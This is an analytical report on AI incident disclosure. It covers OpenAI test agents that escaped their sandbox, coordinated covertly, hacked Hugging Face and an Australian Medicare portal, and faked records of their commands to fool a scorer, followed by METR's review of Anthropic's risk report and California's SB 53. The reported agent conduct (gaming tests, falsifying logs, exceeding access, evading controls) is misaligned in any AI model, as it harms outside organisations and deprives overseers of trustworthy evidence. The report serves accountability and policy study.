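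The report's account of the weeks before the attack is more damaging to OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and exchanging messages through an internal server, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

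The agents then overloaded the server, and on 5 July responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked that route and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

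OpenAI says the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Its responders had identified the board eight days before the 5 July incident, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why.

The delay in the table depends on which alert it is counted from. OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after the alert of 19 July, which is fast, but 23 days after the alert of 27 June. Although there was no break-in to report in June, stopping the test then might well have prevented one. Counting only from when a company recognises a problem makes a company that was slow to recognise it look prompt.

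OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). If the live system includes those improvements, missing this incident would be surprising, and detecting one that looks different would be a harder test.

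### What METR and Redwood Research could see

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

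OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought. They also questioned nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

Before the return visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This check is useful because it tests whether the company has handed over a convenient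 selection.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement.

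Wijk and colleagues state that any redaction OpenAI made that mattered to their conclusions is marked in the report. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which is a serious loss to anyone who wants to know where the behaviour came from. The investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

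The August report is narrower than the inquiry METR had earlier proposed. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. It accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

### Scale and motive

OpenAI's report covers what the agents reached, and Wijk and colleagues counted how many agents took part. About 1,200 agents, all of which were supposed to be working alone, sent over 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of the research model and 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol.

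Both reports trace the trouble to tasks the agents could not do. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving an impossible task.

Wijk and colleagues differ more from OpenAI on the agents' motive. In July OpenAI said the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions". To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make. They attacked Hugging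 Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

By 26 August OpenAI was giving much the same account of the scorer, although it still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Its own evidence fits the investigators' emphasis better, because OpenAI reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag.

An agent that steals an answer inflates one score, but an agent that tries to change the record of what it did threatens the evidence a developer uses to judge the model. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record so that it showed a different command from the one they had run. All the examples the investigators found were small trials of the technique.

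The investigators could not exclude subtler tampering, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete messages on it. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

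The investigators also did not check OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rest largely on data from OpenAI. OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope, so the investigators did not examine why the warnings of May and June went no further.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then bypassed the controls on the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks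 Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI found the breach while searching old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company still had not told Australia two weeks later, when it published its technical report with a plan for better incident response that included clearer authority over when to notify affected parties.

It did so on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 24 September.

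OpenAI was therefore not solely responsible for the last two weeks of the quiet period. The emails show that officials first rated the incident as low in impact, and that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He said the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

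Kwon said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That may explain which inbox OpenAI chose, but not why four weeks passed before anyone wrote to it.

### Whether the delays were justified

Kwon said OpenAI waited those weeks because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. This is the usual argument for waiting, and it has some merit. A company searching billions of runs will find many false alarms, and reporting every one would waste the time of organisations that had not been breached. Some of the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach are also defensible, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found.

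That argument is a poor defence of the 29 days that followed. Hugging Face went public three days after the attack on it ended, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI published its own part in that attack two days after the first alert. Because it moved quickly, its account of the motive was incomplete and it later had to clarify its description of one model, but neither flaw seems to have harmed Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, the extra time let OpenAI say that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but Services Australia had to search its own logs anyway. Kwon himself abandoned the argument at the hearing, saying it was "better to inform even with partial information".

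A second reason for silence is that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps criminals find it. That justifies withholding the details from the public, but the delay can be short. In July, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach without naming the software its agents had exploited to reach the internet, told the software's maker about the flaw, and named the product a week later.

The same reasoning does not justify keeping the flaw from the system's owner, who can repair it. The Medicare portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Concern about the flaw could justify delaying the public announcement until the portal went offline on 15 September, but not the 29-day delay before the email.

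OpenAI had little need to keep quiet to avoid alerting the intruder, because the intruder was its own software and it could stop the tests, which it did on 20 July. Investigators of ordinary break-ins sometimes do keep quiet for that reason.

The victims had good reason to want quick disclosure. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had to treat the intruder as a possible criminal who still held its data. Services Australia did not know it had anything to investigate.

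Other developers gain from early warning too. Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta followed six days later. The timing suggests one company's admission led others to search their records, or at least made it harder for them to stay silent. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that after the Hugging Face attack his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for anything like the Australian breaches and found nothing. If Google knew about its own event in May, announcing it then would have alerted OpenAI before either the Medicare breach or the attack on Hugging Face.

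Companies have the same selfish reason to keep quiet about break-ins as about figures on users in distress. OpenAI's disclosures led to a parliamentary hearing, which a company that hides a similar incident may never face. This is a reason to require every developer to report on the same terms, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome that requirement.

### New deadlines and continuing inquiries

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies an affected party even before the company fully understands what happened, and that it had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also searching its agents' tests back to November 2025, which costs more than $500,000 a day.

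In September, an Australian official cited news reports that OpenAI would publicly disclose incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about twenty business days to send a private email. The new limits would be a clear improvement, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, much as Anthropic decides when its 30 days for analysing an internal model begin.

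Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents, and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency. In October the government was considering whether the hack had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory. On 23 November the minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The public learned only from these messages that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and that its email had sat unread. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

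Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only a short list of serious events, and only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would not have had to report the breach under that wording.

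## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's check of it

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic designed its risk reports to cover unreleased models of this kind, and it publishes them on a schedule, whether or not it has just released a model. In the second report, dated 14 August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

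METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November it concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. It also said that Anthropic had removed most of the strongest evidence from the published account.

### Why a factor of two matters

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to centre on capability thresholds, as most companies' frameworks do. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it also included a commitment to pause. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centres on risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

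Outside review is more important under version 3 because a promise to report is of little use unless readers can trust the reports, while a promise to pause can restrain a company even if nobody reads them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

The policy also contains a threshold for AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the doubling plausibly comes from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

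Rodriguez explains the feared feedback loop in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A better model takes over more of the coding and experiments, so its successor arrives sooner and takes over even more. Each round leaves less time to check a model before staff use it to build the next one. Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. If it has already reached the threshold, those protections should already exist.

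### The evidence in the August report

The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its risk rating in two of four areas, though neither went above "low". One was misalignment in high-stakes settings, which it had previously rated "very low". The other was known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in a classifier for eleven months.

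Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. On a benchmark called CoBench, Anthropic reported scores of 62.8% and 50.3%, against a mark of 85%. Those scores are reassuring only if a model needs to score about 85% before it changes the pace of research, but a model that is far from replacing a researcher can still make that researcher much faster.

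METR had raised a similar objection to the February report in its May 2026 review. METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, in part because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also thought that a staff survey in the February report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

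In August Anthropic addressed the pace of research directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, and reported that the company believed the research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

### The public sentence and the private one

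Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays what METR could disclose about it. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

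The public sentence is defensible if read literally, because the central estimate was below two and Anthropic suspected the true figure was lower. But few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that the company's best estimate was almost exactly two, or that it thought it might already have passed that point. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

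Because the threshold is two, the choice between "about two" and "not yet two" determines whether a reader thinks Anthropic has reached it. It is also hard to see what commercial secret the vaguer sentence protected, since Anthropic had already told its competitors that the speed-up was significant and below two.

### What METR could examine

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, together with a separate review of the August report's section on automated research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

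Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical data on the efficiency of training methods
- measures of the computing power used for training
- headcount, and records attributing progress to particular staff
- internal surveys and documents on what AI contributes to the research
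- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

METR called this access unprecedented, and it was far greater than the six days METR and Redwood Research had spent at OpenAI's offices over the summer. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of what those models could do.

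Midway through METR's review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the decision did not suppress a finding, but outsiders have no other way to find out. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

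If METR's staff had any bias, it probably wasn't towards finding a dramatic result. Zvi writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

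The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption affects the estimate because when a model solves harder tasks than its predecessor, its measured improvement depends on how much harder they are, which nobody can observe directly. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

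When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another weakness of the index is that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

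METR also drew on interviews and on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. The estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

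Even the lowest of these estimates is above one, so there is good evidence that progress sped up. The evidence that the pace doubled is much weaker.

### Counting models the public has never seen

Anthropic had published lower estimates of its own in its system cards.

| Document | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, 14 August 2026 | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2; one indicator implied 1.97 |
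| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, 5 November 2026 | 1.9 on benchmarks; about 2 overall |

The figures in the last three rows come from Zvi, who says the rise from about 1.7 to 1.9 is due to including recent internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three of these by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public has seen.

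A few extra models can change the estimate a good deal. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year and a new model scored 8 points above that trend. This could be a single jump before progress returns to 10 points a year, or the start of a steeper climb. Outsiders would have to wait for the next release to find out. The company's staff would know sooner from their unreleased models. Six months later, the best of these would score about 5 points higher if the old pace had resumed and about 10 points higher if the pace had doubled.

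Zvi thinks outsiders who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one leap with its Mythos models and then continued at the old rate. He says the internal models rule out that explanation. METR was more cautious, concluding only that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

METR placed the unreleased models on the same timeline as the others by using the date each became available to most of Anthropic's staff. This date would be useful in every developer's reports because it would show how long a model had been in use inside the company before outsiders learned of it, without revealing how the model was built.

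The Opus 5.5 card gave 1.5 as a minimum, which is consistent with everything that came later, so the rise to 1.9 does not show a change that happened in six weeks. But a reader who relied on the card to judge the current pace would have assumed a lower number than the one Anthropic had already written down privately.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. Rodriguez summarises the case for AI as the cause by saying that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started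 the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

Several other numbers are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much more productive staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them, October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Over 2 times | One METR researcher's estimate of the rise in a researcher's total output from coding agents alone |
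| 1.9 times | METR's estimate of the growth in benchmark progress |
| 26% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 |

The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Mythos 5. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence and had explained in May why such surveys are unreliable.

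Producing eight times as much code does not make research eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the job. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, and nothing else changed, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher behind the third figure, used several economic models that also treat coding as only part of the job, and in all of them the speed of research more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, which would not hold if AI writes longer or worse code. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

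If researchers get twice as much done, the company may not progress twice as fast, because each experiment still has to wait for computing power and many lead nowhere. But faster coding can change which experiments people attempt. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

Anthropic publishes the 26% figure in its R&D Automation Index. The share was under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. A 26% share is too small to double the speed of research by itself. Even if that work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old speed, the research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which is what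 Anthropic's staff told METR.

The index is also a poor basis for forecasting, because the result depends heavily on the curve a forecaster chooses. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 100% early in 2028, while growth by a constant multiple reaches it within three months of August, which is hardly credible.

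METR saw early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view on this changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its assessment.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed what it called the company's early-warning threshold.

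Both can be true, because the threshold concerns the speed of research and is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. A company could double its pace of research with models that are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. It would then have less time to prepare for stronger models, which is why METR also saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further.

Cotra went further than her colleagues and concluded from their report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Prospective investors could read this in the first week of November, less than three months after the public risk report had given a more reassuring impression.

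Some of the disagreement is about whether a developer has to show that a threshold has been crossed or rule it out. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with two near the middle, so the benchmark data can't establish whether the factor is above two. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty over GPT-5.3-Codex and chose the higher cybersecurity rating because it couldn't rule it out. By the same rule, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed in August, since it had written privately that a factor above two was plausible.

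The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy, as Cotra describes it, uses the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. METR acknowledged that the company may have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025. To illustrate with invented numbers, if scores now rise by 19 points a year and rose by 10 a year during METR's baseline period, the ratio is 1.9. If Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year without much help from AI, the policy's ratio would be only 1.6. But AI was already helping with some of the work by 2025, and if that help raised the baseline, METR's ratio would understate the change.

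The public sentence also differed slightly from the threshold in what it measured. It described how much AI sped up Anthropic's research, whereas the threshold is met if overall progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic could then meet both conditions and still truthfully say that AI had not doubled its pace.

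The words "observe or expect" also count against Anthropic. Its central estimate is just under two and it has stronger models in training, so it has good reason to expect to reach two. On the available evidence, METR's word "plausible" is the safest description of whether the threshold had been crossed in July. By October, the case for treating it as crossed was strong.

### Who could remove what

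Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's two reports, and METR could not veto the removals. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR's main report included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

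METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely in the public version, but Anthropic removed more than half of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

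These terms are better for readers than unexplained redactions. In the table of contents of its February risk report, Anthropic listed one appendix only as redacted, so readers could tell that something was missing but not whether it mattered. METR's readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing and that the conclusions depend on it. They still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence well, and METR itself wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

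Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

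The roadmap argument is good where the evidence identifies which methods produced the gains. It is less convincing for broad totals and for forecasts that don't mention methods. Outsiders also can't tell whether the motive for a deletion was this concern or a commercial one, because the same deletion serves both, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. McCandlish is not a neutral judge either, because the company's policy requires the person in his post to approve every risk report.

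Brinsa objects that the public received the conclusion late and without the evidence. He thinks that if models help build their successors, any oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. Zvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

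A subpoena would partly address McCandlish's objection, because legislators could read the evidence without publishing it. Anthropic could also show the full report to a second evaluator under a confidentiality agreement and let that evaluator say publicly whether it agrees with METR. Neither step would give competitors a roadmap, as long as the readers kept the material secure.

Zvi also infers from the redactions that METR's hidden case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, but the inference isn't safe, because METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

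METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. To its credit, it criticised them anyway, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Reporting on a schedule instead of at release

The best argument for scheduled reports is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic hadn't released Models 2, 3 and 4 when METR described them, so no launch had prompted it to publish a card. If AI makes research dangerously fast, it will do so through models that staff already use. California now requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require them to publish the summaries.

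A company that must finish its safety report before launching a model also has a commercial reason to finish it quickly, and a rival's announcement can shorten the time further. No revenue depends on a report due every three to six months, so its writers can spend longer on difficult questions. They can also include problems that aren't specific to one launch, such as the classifier gap that Anthropic had missed for eleven months.

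Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He found the report moderately reassuring, assuming the company had not left out the worst without saying so.

But the lack of a commercial deadline is also a weakness. A company that has promised to publish a card before launch has to finish it or delay the product. A scheduled report doesn't delay any launch, and by the time outsiders read it, the models may have been in use for months. Customers also need to know about a model on the day they start using it, and a report that covers many models may tell them little about that one. Anthropic publishes both kinds of document, which seems right, since neither can replace the other.

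Length is another drawback. Zvi complained mildly about having another 186 pages to read every so often, nearly all of them new. Few people will read that much closely.

The most serious drawback is that scheduled reports go out of date, and outside review adds to the delay. METR published its review 83 days after the August report and 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two stronger models, so METR's agreement that the risk was low did not apply to the company's most capable systems. The same thing had happened in the spring, when METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of the February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it left out the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview.

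Acceleration makes this worse, because if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, six months between reports now contain as much progress as a year used to. Anthropic could fix this, for example, by publishing a short update, in addition to its scheduled reports, whenever an internal model exceeds the best one in the last report by a set number of AECI points. A fixed number of points would leave less room for argument than the company's existing 30-day rule for internal models, although Anthropic would still calculate the score.

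McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the pace of its research "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To resolve the dispute over the threshold, Anthropic would need to state which earlier period is its baseline, its best estimate and range for the current pace, and how sure it must be before treating the threshold as crossed.

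## What the law requires developers to publish in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Until 2026, a developer could release a frontier model in the United States without publishing anything about its safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, ended that when it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its wording and take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the same kind of model since August 2025. It requires more evidence than the American laws do, but most of that evidence goes to a regulator and is not published.

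### Who has to report in California

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers any developer of a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on. OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That reason would fail under SB 53 if the model had passed the computing threshold, because the law applies regardless of how a model ranks against its competitors.

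A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law's civil penalty and most of its duties apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue must therefore publish only a short list of basic facts, and faces no penalty under this law for leaving them out.

The duties concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.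 Bias, privacy and the treatment of users in distress fall outside this definition. In October 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, and publishing them would still be voluntary today.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and how it reviews the evidence before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The company chooses what to promise, but breaking a published promise violates state law, which is how the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex became a legal one. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

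### What must appear by release day

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 set no deadline for reports on individual models.

For every covered developer, the report must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
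- the model's release date
- the languages and the kinds of output it supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

Most of this is ordinary product information. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put this information in a system card or model card, so a company that already publishes a good card on launch day has little to add.

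SB 53 is more specific about when developers must publish than about what they must publish. It doesn't require them to report a test's sample size, the source of its prompts, the exact model version or the state of the safeguards. The summary of results can be a single sentence with no figures. Developers must state how far outsiders were involved, which Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do, but they don't have to name those outsiders.

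Nor does a developer owe a transparency report on a model that it shelves before deployment, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Reports that go only to the state

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they specify. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

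Incident reports go to the same office and are also exempt. A developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of such an incident is narrow and covers four kinds of event. The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury. Theft of a frontier model's weights would therefore not be reportable if nobody was hurt. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless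 this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

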